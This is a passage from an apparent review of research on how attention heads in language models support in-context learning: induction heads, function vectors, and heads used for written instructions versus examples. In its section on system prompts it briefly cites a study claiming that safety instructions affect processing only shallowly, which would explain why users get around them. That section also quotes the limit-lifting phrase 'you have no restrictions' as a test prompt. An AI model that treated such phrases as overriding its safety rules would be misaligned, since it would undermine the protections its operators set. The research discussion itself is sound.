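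Across six tasks, adding the vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and its accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%. In Llama 2 70B, using a vector built from 100 heads, zero-shot accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. When Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's average residual vector instead of the selected heads' outputs, zero-shot accuracy reached only 9.5%.

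The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of the inserted word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The vector is the same for every word, so it can't contain the antonym itself. It must cause later layers to compute the antonym, which fits the finding that adding the vector in late layers has much less effect.

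Quite different directions can apparently trigger the same task, so a model need not have one fixed vector for each task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors from open-ended prompts are nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same concept. They also found other heads whose outputs represent the concept more consistently across formats. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that vectors built from written instructions mostly involve different heads from those built from examples.

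### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both accounts in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score, which is the causal effect described above, averaged over tasks. They classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five.

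The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score. This overlap makes ablation results harder to interpret. The largest Pythia model has 1,024 heads, so ablating the top 10% by induction score removes about 102 of them, probably including many function-vector heads, and the loss of those heads could explain any drop in accuracy.

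Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations again, but when they ablated induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa. They replaced the outputs of 1 to 20% of heads with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to score the heads. Each prompt had ten examples.

Without exclusions, ablating either kind of head lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did, and ablating function-vector heads lowered it most. With exclusions, ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two kinds widened as models grew. The two kinds had similar effects only in the smallest model. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads.

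Yin and Steinhardt got a different result when they measured loss, comparing the 50th and 500th tokens of 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the benefit of extra text more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads.

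The earlier disagreement came largely from using the name "in-context learning" for both predicting long texts and doing few-shot tasks. Long texts repeat names and phrases, and a head that finds the last "Aunt" and copies the "Sally" after it helps to predict them. In a few-shot antonym task, the answer usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so the head can't copy it. Evidence that induction heads lower the loss over a long text was therefore weak evidence that they explain few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt think this confusion of the two abilities mattered more than the other two differences from earlier work, namely the correlation between scores and the use of small models.

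The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much they help the model answer few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens, so the first should predict few-shot accuracy better, even on new tasks. But that advantage doesn't explain why ablating induction heads did no more harm than ablating random heads.

Some function-vector heads start out as induction heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

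Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a step toward a more effective mechanism. Another possibility is that these heads continue to do induction alongside other things, which spreads out their attention and lowers their induction score. The first idea doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second doesn't easily explain why ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would help show whether function-vector heads depend on them.

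### High induction scores without reliance

Larger models still use induction heads for some tasks. Bajaj and colleagues gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. They measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had originally followed it. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probability fell from 0.42% with the top induction head ablated to 0.02% with the top 100 ablated. Ablating random heads usually raised the probability. When Llama and Qwen models had to repeat lists of 14 letters in order, ablating induction heads also did more harm than ablating random heads.

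The ranking of heads used for these ablations may be rough, because most heads within a model had similar induction scores. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the mean score was 0.34 and the standard deviation was 0.05. Yin and Steinhardt's models had a long tail of heads with low scores.

Copying lists depends on the behaviour that the induction score measures. For other tasks, a high score may indicate little about whether the model relies on the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction during training. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, and others on the same kind of text with short snippets mixed in. Models of the same size were trained for the same number of steps. In the main version, each snippet was a run of 20 random tokens, repeated once. The chance of inserting a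 snippet before each text started at 50% and fell to zero over training.

The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers of the two smaller models, but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the smaller models did about equally well with and without snippets, and the largest did best with natural text alone. Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer (at least one), or the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on these tasks, with the effect of random ablation in brackets.

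| Model size | Natural text only | With repeated snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 (+17.0) | −4.9 (+7.3) |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 (−4.2) | −10.3 (+3.8) |
| 1 billion | −19.5 (−4.0) | −14.5 (−2.6) |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained on natural text alone rely more on their induction heads than models also trained on the snippets, which develop redundant ones. The first column in each condition supports this, but the comparison with random ablation is less clear. At 0.5 billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt 10.4 points more than ablating random heads in the natural-text model, and 14.1 points more in the snippet model. One random ablation also improved accuracy by 17%, which suggests the results are very noisy.

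At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had the earlier and higher peaks in induction score, so that result isn't clear evidence that strong induction can fail to improve few-shot performance either. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the models trained with them were slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment does show that making induction appear earlier in small models needn't make them better at few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are better evidence that large models can have heads with high induction scores that hardly matter for such tasks.

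### Induction that depends on context

Simple induction is less reliable when different tokens have followed the current token earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". Both "Antonio" and "Francisco" followed "San" earlier. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found an induction head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", and another in an earlier layer that attended about equally to both. The two heads differed in the same way on average over 32 test prompts.

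To study this without help from word meanings, researchers built sequences from chunks that each contain the same few random tokens in a different order. For example, the chunks could be *abc*, *bca* and *cba*, repeated many times in random order. In *bca*, the token after *c* is *a*, but in *cba* it is *b*. A head can't predict the next token just by attending to every token that has followed *c*. It also has to pick out the earlier chunks that match the current one.

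Three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learned to predict such sequences from the prompt alone. As the sequence went on, some induction heads in later layers increasingly attended to successors from the right kind of chunk. Induction heads in earlier layers didn't show this change. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to guessing and severely impaired the largest, while zeroing the same number of other heads did much less harm.

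Saanum and colleagues then looked for heads that could supply the missing context. They trained probes on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. The probes were over 90% accurate for several heads, which Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads. One of these, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, attended to the preceding token, like the previous-token heads in the standard two-step induction circuit.

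They set this head's output to zero and watched an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, which it should not have been able to do if the first head had only been recording the preceding token. But it almost completely lost its ability to choose successors from the right context. In the example above, it would still attend to what had followed *c*, but often in the wrong chunk.

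Here, context changes what an induction head reads. Since the head's attention moved, the information it lost must normally reach it through its queries or keys. A head that attends only to the previous token can provide wider context because that token's position may already contain information from further back. The induction head probably still found successors because other heads also record the preceding token.

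The detailed analysis covers only one pair of heads, but a broader test supports the same conclusion. Setting all heads with a probe accuracy above 85% to zero made the models' predictions much worse and made induction heads attend to the wrong context more often, while zeroing random heads had a much smaller effect. The probe is less direct evidence because it detects whether two neighbouring chunks match rather than which chunk the model is in.

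### Recognising a task and learning it

Researchers distinguish two things a model can do with examples in a prompt. Task recognition is identifying the possible answers, and task learning is working out how inputs map to them. If film reviews in the prompt are labeled "positive" and "negative", a model could work out that it should answer with one of those words and still not know which one fits a new review.

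Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that do each job. Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, and $u_y$ the vector that the final matrix uses to compute the logit of label $y$. The label vectors together span a small subspace, and $\Pi a$ is the part of $a$ that lies in it. If $y^*$ is the right label, the two scores are

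$$\text{TR} = \lVert \Pi a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_y)}{\lVert \Pi a \rVert} .$$

Suppose there are two labels whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A head that writes 3 units towards each label has a recognition score of 4.2, but its learning score is 0 because it promotes both labels equally. A head that writes 3 units towards the correct label and 1 towards the incorrect one has a recognition score of 3.2 and a learning score of 0.63.

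Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B on seven classification tasks, with eight examples per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that used a permitted label fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the model still mostly answered with a permitted label.

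They also scrambled the letters of the example texts, so the model couldn't learn from them which text gets which label. Ablating learning heads then made almost no difference, while ablating recognition heads was still very harmful. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, ablating recognition heads had little effect, and ablating learning heads did about the same damage as with the original labels.

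The two jobs therefore seem fairly separate. The last result doesn't fit the term "task recognition" well, though, because heads that identify whatever labels the examples use should also matter when the labels are 0 and 1. These heads may instead promote particular words such as "positive" and "negative", and different heads may promote other labels.

Induction heads had more in common with recognition heads than with learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attended more to the new input. Ablating induction heads also made the model give answers outside the label set. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads barely matter, but Yang and colleagues also ablated heads that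 do both jobs. The answers in their tasks also usually appear in the prompt, which makes copying more useful than it is for antonyms.

Adding vectors built from recognition heads to zero-shot prompts restored few-shot accuracy on the classification tasks. Vectors built from learning heads helped less on those tasks, but they worked better for writing a positive or negative film review, where there is no fixed list of answers.

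### Removing irrelevant information

Without examples, a prompt such as "Donald Trump, label:" doesn't specify the task, so the answer could be "President" or "Male". Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that the model's internal state contains information relevant to many such tasks at once, and that examples help by removing information the intended task doesn't need.

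Cho and colleagues first tested a filter on the residual vector $x$ at the last token of a zero-shot prompt. The filter replaces $x$ with $x\,W_{\text{enc}} W_{\text{dec}}$, where $W_{\text{enc}}$ reduces the vector to a few numbers and $W_{\text{dec}}$ expands them back to a full-sized vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, $x$ has 2,048 entries, so a filter that keeps two dimensions discards nearly all of the vector. They trained only the filter and prevented the last token from attending to earlier text in the remaining layers. Filters that kept less than 1% of the dimensions greatly raised accuracy on classifying film reviews, which was close to zero without a filter.

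This shows that a small part of the vector is enough for the task, but removal may not fully explain the improvement. The second matrix can also add something new, such as a direction that promotes the label words. Retraining only that matrix switched the answers from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B" with an accuracy of 0.84, while retraining only the first matrix gave an accuracy of 0.

Cho and colleagues then checked whether real examples have a similar effect. As they added examples to ordinary prompts, a growing share of the variation between residual vectors in later layers fell within the subspace the filter had picked out. Accuracy also rose, and it levelled off at about the same number of examples as this share did. They searched for attention heads whose removal reduced the share, which they called denoising heads. These rarely overlapped with induction heads, and the ones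 the team examined attended mostly to the new input rather than the examples.

The most informative ablation used prompts in which the right label was missing from the examples, so the model couldn't copy it. With eight examples, Llama 3.2 1B was right 14.5% of the time. Setting the denoising heads to zero lowered this to 1.1%, while setting random heads to zero lowered it to 10.7%. When at least one example had the right label, setting the denoising heads to zero lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 56.5%, compared with 69.0% for random heads.

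Cho and colleagues conclude that induction and denoising heads together account for almost all in-context learning. The results from larger models support this less well. Accuracy with missing labels fell from 21.7% to 7.5% in Llama 3 8B, but only from 48.7% to 37.5% in the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B. Cho and colleagues searched only some of these models' layers, so they may have missed other denoising heads.

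The account also doesn't cover tasks where each input needs a different answer, such as naming a country's capital. Classification maps many inputs to a few answers, so a model can discard most of what distinguishes one input from another. No filter improved on the zero-shot baseline for naming capitals, although one did for naming a person's profession, where many people share an answer. Antonyms are closer to the capitals case, so removing information probably can't explain them either.

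### Task representations that form just before the answer

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a representation of the task is present from the first few examples onwards and gets steadily clearer, as one might expect if the examples build it up. The experiments use Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They rely on task vectors, which are similar to function vectors but come from the whole residual stream at one layer instead of selected heads. Li, Campbell and colleagues save the vector at the colon just before the answer in a few-shot prompt, then use it to overwrite the vector at the same place in a zero-shot prompt.

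Prompts with more examples produced better task vectors. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the accuracy the vectors restored rose roughly in line with the model's own few-shot accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the fruits and counting the colours in a list of three items. On these tasks, even vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, perhaps because counting needs intermediate results that a single vector doesn't capture.

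Li and colleagues then saved vectors at other points in the format, such as the letter that marks each question and the line break before each answer. Copying these vectors to the same points in a zero-shot prompt almost never restored the task. Yet a probe could identify the task from the vectors almost perfectly at all of these points, and nearly as well on a subset of tasks that shared a vocabulary.

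One explanation is that the model keeps track of the task throughout the text but forms a usable representation only when it is about to answer. A simpler explanation is that the patches failed because a vector at an earlier position can help only if later positions read from it, and in a zero-shot prompt they may not. When the experimenters moved the vector from the colon before the *question* to the colon before the answer, it restored part of the task. So some of the necessary information was already present earlier, where it had little effect.

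The vectors could also cover only part of a longer task. If the examples asked for one operation on the first word and a different one on the second, the vector from the colon usually restored only the first operation. Vectors for the later parts formed at the commas between answers, although patching the commas alone didn't fully restore those parts. When the same operation applied to every word, or to a list as a whole, one vector sometimes covered the whole answer.

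These experiments all patched one layer at a time and used simple tasks with clear boundaries. A model writing long prose may spread its representation of the task over more layers and positions. Even on these simple tasks, a probe's success at detecting the task at a position poorly predicted whether the activations there could make the model perform it.

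## Do written instructions use the same heads as examples?

A prompt can set the antonym task with examples ("hot: cold, wet: dry, big:") or with an instruction ("Give the opposite of this word: big"). In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered about 85% of questions correctly on roughly 50 simple tasks, whether it had ten examples or a good instruction, compared with 8% when it saw only the input word. If the model forms the same representation of the task in both cases, one might expect the same heads to produce it.

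Two studies have run versions of a test that compares the heads used for written instructions with those used for examples. One found that most of the heads differ, and the other found that most are shared. Shared heads aren't strict evidence of a shared vector, because two different heads can write the same vector, and one head can write different vectors on different prompts.

### Function vectors from instructions

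The function vectors described so far came from examples, and the experimenters chose the heads by testing them on prompts with shuffled answers. Doing the same with instructions required two changes.

First, the researchers needed many instructions for each task, so they showed examples to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, and had it write instructions such as "Reverse the semantic meaning". For each task and each model under study, they kept the five that worked best. Second, an instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed another kind of uninformative prompt. They used random tokens, snippets of Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks, all similar to the real instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned them. Instead of "Create an opposing term", for example, they might use "Based in Toledo" or "Provide the plural version".

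They then averaged each head's score over tasks and baselines, and built the vector from the 20 highest-scoring heads. Adding it a third of the way through the layers raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best of 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. So a single vector can also restore much, but not all, of an instruction's effect.

Most of the heads found with written instructions were different from those found with examples. The two lists of 20 heads had seven in common in each version of Llama-3.2-3B (base and instruction-tuned) and four in each version of Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

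The effect of instructions also seems to be spread over more heads. In the same four models, the top 20 heads for examples had average scores 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as the top 20 for instructions. For the top 100, the ratio was 1.8 to 3.4. If many heads have similar scores, small errors can change which ones make the top 20, so some of the disagreement between the lists may be noise.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector rather than from a second source of information.

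### Are the instruction heads more general?

The researchers also tested each set of heads in the other setting. They report that heads found with instructions are more useful for examples than heads found with examples are for instructions. The table shows how much one head raised the probability of the right answer on average, in percentage points.

| Model | Examples: example heads | Examples: instruction heads | Instructions: instruction heads | Instructions: example heads |
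|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads were more useful for examples than example heads were for instructions (0.37 against 0.19 in the last row). The researchers conclude that models follow instructions using heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

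The asymmetry reverses when each set's effect is measured as a share of the best available effect. Instruction heads had 16 to 25% of the effect that example heads had on examples, while example heads had 28 to 50% of the effect that instruction heads had on instructions. The comparison concerns the top heads, whose effects are larger with examples, although the researchers point out that the median head has a larger effect with instructions.

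The other evidence comes from hybrid vectors, which take heads found with one kind of prompt and use their outputs recorded on the other kind. Instruction heads with outputs from examples usually worked better than example heads with outputs from instructions. This could also be because outputs recorded on examples make better vectors whichever heads they come from, so the asymmetry is weaker evidence than the small overlap.

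### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, instead looked for heads by multiplying a head's output by the model's final matrix, which normally produces the logits, and reading off the ten highest-scoring tokens. For some heads, these tokens described the task. One head's list included "opposite" and "reverse" on antonym prompts, and another's included "cities" and "towns" on prompts about capital cities.

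Lexical task heads are defined using a list of descriptive words for each task. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the task's list. It qualifies for a prompting style, such as instructions, if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Counting only prompts the model answered correctly, an average of 73% of these heads were shared between examples and instructions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, across 17 tasks.

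When the prompt is an instruction, a head could qualify just by copying a word from it. "The capital city of Japan is" already contains "city", and contextual entrainment alone might raise that word's score. Copying can't explain why the same head produces "cities" after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", because that prompt contains no such word.

To test whether these heads matter, Yang and colleagues recorded their average outputs on one kind of prompt, multiplied them by a constant, and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from examples and from instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not. The shared heads therefore produce interchangeable signals for examples and instructions, though they recovered between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task.

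The effect depends on how much the heads' outputs are multiplied. When the model was writing JavaScript, outputs from the heads for "Python" had no visible effect at their normal size. At six times that size the model switched to Python, and at ten times it mostly repeated the word "Python". As with steering, results at such strengths provide little evidence about ordinary use.

### Why one wording works and another fails

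Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonym questions can differ by a factor of four depending on the prompt. Yang and colleagues propose that good and poor wordings activate the same lexical task heads, but poor ones activate them too weakly. When a poorly worded prompt asks who makes the Bluesmobile, the model may name the film the car appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of the carmaker, Dodge.

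Correct answers tended to come with more active lexical task heads and larger outputs from them. Adding examples to the prompt had a similar effect. On 14 of the 17 tasks, either the number of active heads or the size of their outputs rose along with accuracy. These correlations don't show that the heads caused the improvement, so the researchers also took failed prompts and replaced the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful ones. This repaired some of the failures and led more of the later "retrieval heads", whose outputs decode to the answer itself, to produce the right answer.

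A prompt can also activate heads for a competing task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the second example could show either a product's maker or its country, and the model answered "America". Such prompts weakened the heads for "company" and strengthened those for "country".

The same thing happened when the task was to choose a number from a pair. The model followed the rule "choose the even number" 94% of the time when the examples fitted only that rule, but never when they also fitted "choose the first number". Yang and colleagues count these cases as failures, but the examples supported choosing the first number equally well. The result therefore supports the view that the heads track how the model interprets a task more than the view that weak activation makes the model fail.

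### How both results can be true

The two studies are mostly about different heads. Yang and colleagues compared their lexical task heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found little overlap. One set can therefore differ between prompting styles while the other is largely shared.

The scores favour different kinds of head. A function-vector score averages a head's effect on the answer over all tasks, so a head that writes "opposite" on antonym prompts and does little elsewhere would score poorly. The lexical score is calculated per task and doesn't require any effect on the answer, but it misses heads whose outputs don't correspond to words. Adler and colleagues instead choose heads for function vectors by how far each head's output on a task differs from what its average behaviour predicts.

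The cutoffs also affect the overlap. With a fixed list of 20, a head that ranks 19th for examples and 21st for instructions counts as unshared. With the 10% rule, a head that names the task on 90% of example prompts but only 11% of instruction prompts counts as shared. So the 73% figure doesn't mean that the two styles use the heads to the same degree.

Counting only correct answers probably raises the figure as well. Failed prompts activate fewer of these heads, so including them would leave fewer heads that qualify in both styles. But this can't explain much of the gap between the studies, because the function-vector experiments also averaged head outputs only over prompts the model answered correctly.

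One possible explanation for both results is that partly different heads extract the task from examples and from instructions, and a more widely shared set then represents it in a form that retrieval heads can use. Yang and colleagues also expect the first stage to differ, since the task must be inferred from examples but is stated in instructions. Neither study tested whether function-vector heads feed lexical task heads. An experimenter could check by ablating the function-vector heads and seeing whether the output of the lexical task heads still names the task.

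### Disabling one and keeping the other

If examples and instructions depend on different heads, it should be possible to disable the heads used for one and leave the other working. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tried this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and used gradient descent to find values that kept performance high with instructions but made it as low as possible with examples. They fitted the values on five tasks, tested them on a sixth, and then repeated the experiment with the two formats reversed.

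The settings carried over to the new task. Accuracy in the format they were meant to disable fell to about zero, while the other format usually still worked to some extent. On forming plurals, disabling instructions lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, but with examples only from 98% to 92%. Disabling examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. When examples were disabled, performance with instructions held up on three of the six tasks. When instructions were disabled, performance with examples held up on four.

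This is good evidence that the two formats don't rely on exactly the same heads, but it probably overstates the separation. The search selects heads that distinguish the formats, and it rewards making the right answer unlikely, which goes further than removing knowledge of the task. The instruction prompts also contained one example each, so they didn't test instructions alone.

The search also doesn't identify a unique set of heads. Nam and colleagues ran a simpler version ten times on questions about syntax, looking only for heads that help with a task. In the same model, 73% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but only 0.7% did in all ten. Different sets of heads can apparently perform the same function, as with the entrainment heads.

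### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction vectors worked better in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. In the OLMo-2 family, which includes a model from each stage of this training, the vectors improved after training on sample responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

The base models could often use an instruction vector that they couldn't produce well themselves. Adding a tuned model's instruction vector to its base version raised accuracy substantially in three base models, nearly to the level of the tuned ones, but had little or a slightly negative effect in the Llama-3.2 models. Base models also have lexical task heads, mostly in the same places as in the tuned versions, though fewer on most tasks. Much of the mechanism for carrying out a task therefore seems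 to exist before instruction tuning, which may mainly improve how the model turns a written instruction into a signal that this mechanism can use.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, looked for the weights responsible for such changes. A head may look important only because it collects what earlier components produced. To separate the two, they gave a base model the tuned model's weights for a single component $c$, kept the input the same, and measured

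$$E(c) = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}\right],$$

where $F$ is the similarity between the model's internal state and a direction that represents the instruction. If $F$ is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the swap, the component accounts for a fifth of the difference.

Sun and colleagues found that components in early layers were the most likely source of the instruction signal. Heads in the middle layers gathered it and passed it on, and later components turned it into a response. Some heads that carry an instruction may therefore have gained that role because training changed other parts of the model. The method swaps only a head's query and output matrices, not its key and value matrices, so it can't capture everything about the head.

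### System prompts

The instructions in these studies mostly ask for a single word. Deployed models usually receive a system prompt, a block of text before the user's first message that may set a persona, a format or safety rules. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared 20 such prompts in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured whole layers rather than heads, using

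$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert},$$

where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the centred activations for the same user question with and without the system prompt, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the activations have the same arrangement relative to one another. Usama and Chang count a layer as changed if the average score is below 0.95.

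In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed 50% of layers on average and format prompts 45%, but safety prompts changed only 7%. Yet a probe could identify the type of prompt at every layer, with 98% accuracy on average. Usama and Chang conclude that models represent safety instructions, but that the instructions have only a shallow effect on processing. They think this helps explain why users can get around such instructions.

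The experiment doesn't test this well, because it used 100 general questions about facts, reasoning and writing. An instruction to speak like a Shakespearean actor applies to every answer, but a rule about refusing harmful requests has little effect when none of the questions are harmful. The probe may also have learned to recognise the individual prompts, which would inflate its accuracy.

Usama and Chang also found that safety rules and the instruction "you have no restrictions" changed activations in nearly the same pattern across layers, with a correlation of 0.997, and they infer that both use the same pathways. But CKA measures how much the arrangement of activations changes, not the direction of the change. Rotating every activation vector in the same way would leave the score at 1, even if later heads then read something quite different. Two opposite instructions could therefore get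 the same score at every layer while using different heads or making the same heads do different things.

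## Does a new instruction change what the same heads do with the same facts?

Testing whether an instruction changes what a head does requires observing that head under two instructions while keeping everything else the same. Comparisons between tasks rarely do this, because different tasks usually come with different text. If a head behaves differently on a question about colours than on one about names, the change in wording alone could explain it. Earlier studies showed that different tasks use some of the same heads, and they give some idea of how a shared head's role can vary.

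### Shared heads in different tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the Mary and John task with a question about coloured objects. In the second task, GPT-2 medium sees one worked example, then reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's colour. They traced a circuit for each task with path patching, keeping the most important 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits contained 32 heads between them, 25 of which were in both.

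In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and late mover heads copy the answer. In the names task, inhibition heads between these two groups reduce the movers' attention to the repeated name. In the colours task, three other heads instead collect information about the object in question and direct the movers' attention to its colour.

The inhibition heads, which are essential for the other task, were active in the colour task too, but they attended to all the colours on the table without favouring the wrong ones. Replacing their outputs with outputs from another prompt improved the model's preference for the right colour by 1 to 3%, so the heads were a mild hindrance here.

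GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. When they also did this to a fourth head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. The experimenters had to know the right answer to do this, so the model might be unable to produce the signal itself. But the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads evidently works in both tasks.

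Counting shared components can overstate how much computation tasks have in common. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, but 14 were whole feedforward layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the first token. Two tasks also count as sharing a head even if they use different features in it. In their work on lexical task heads, Yang and colleagues report that a head used by several tasks often produces a different output for each.

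A shared head's effect on the answer can also vary between tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides such heads in Pythia-410M into "writers", which raise the right answer's logit, and "cancellers", which lower it. When the model had to name a capital city, ablating either of two groups of cancellers found on other tasks raised the right answer's logit. Ablating one of those groups made no clear difference when the model had to give an antonym.

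*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) shows that a question can change which items in a list a head attends to. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of objects, followed by a request to find one type of object. Certain heads in the middle layers attended from the last token to the fruit when the request was for a fruit, and to the vehicle when it was for a vehicle. The researchers saved these heads' query vectors from a "fruit" prompt and patched them into a "vehicle" prompt with a different list. With 79 heads patched, the model picked the fruit from the new list in 86% of cases.

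They then also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, and the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. The question therefore seems to set the heads' queries, while the keys carry what each item is. These heads matter much more for some requests than for others. Blocking their attention to the list cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% when the model had to pick an item, but blocking the corresponding heads for counting left accuracy at 89.8%.

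The order of the text also matters. When the question came before the list, patching the queries had almost no effect. The model apparently marked matching items as it read them and looked up the marks at the end. To test this, Sharma and colleagues replaced one item's vectors with vectors from a prompt whose question was about that kind of item, and made sure no other item was marked. The model then chose the marked item, although it didn't match either question the model was working with.

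### One set of facts, two questions

Mohapatra and Bassett keep the facts identical and also measure how a head affects later parts of the network. Their prompts replace the A, B and C of their earlier three-link example with made-up names such as "Pibepaka", so the model cannot get the answer from anything it learned in training.

The path question again asks whether the links from A to B and from B to C are both present, and the direct-link question asks whether the link from A to C is present. Each link can be present or absent, so there are eight possible sets of facts. The two questions have opposite answers for four of them, and the measurements of influence and importance use only those four.

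In each of five models, Mohapatra and Bassett chose three heads at increasing depth, H1, H2 and H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They took all measurements at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads are in layers 1, 26 and 32, and the residual stream point is at layer 34. They kept both the heads and the facts fixed across questions. If they had picked the top heads separately for each question, that choice alone could have produced a difference.

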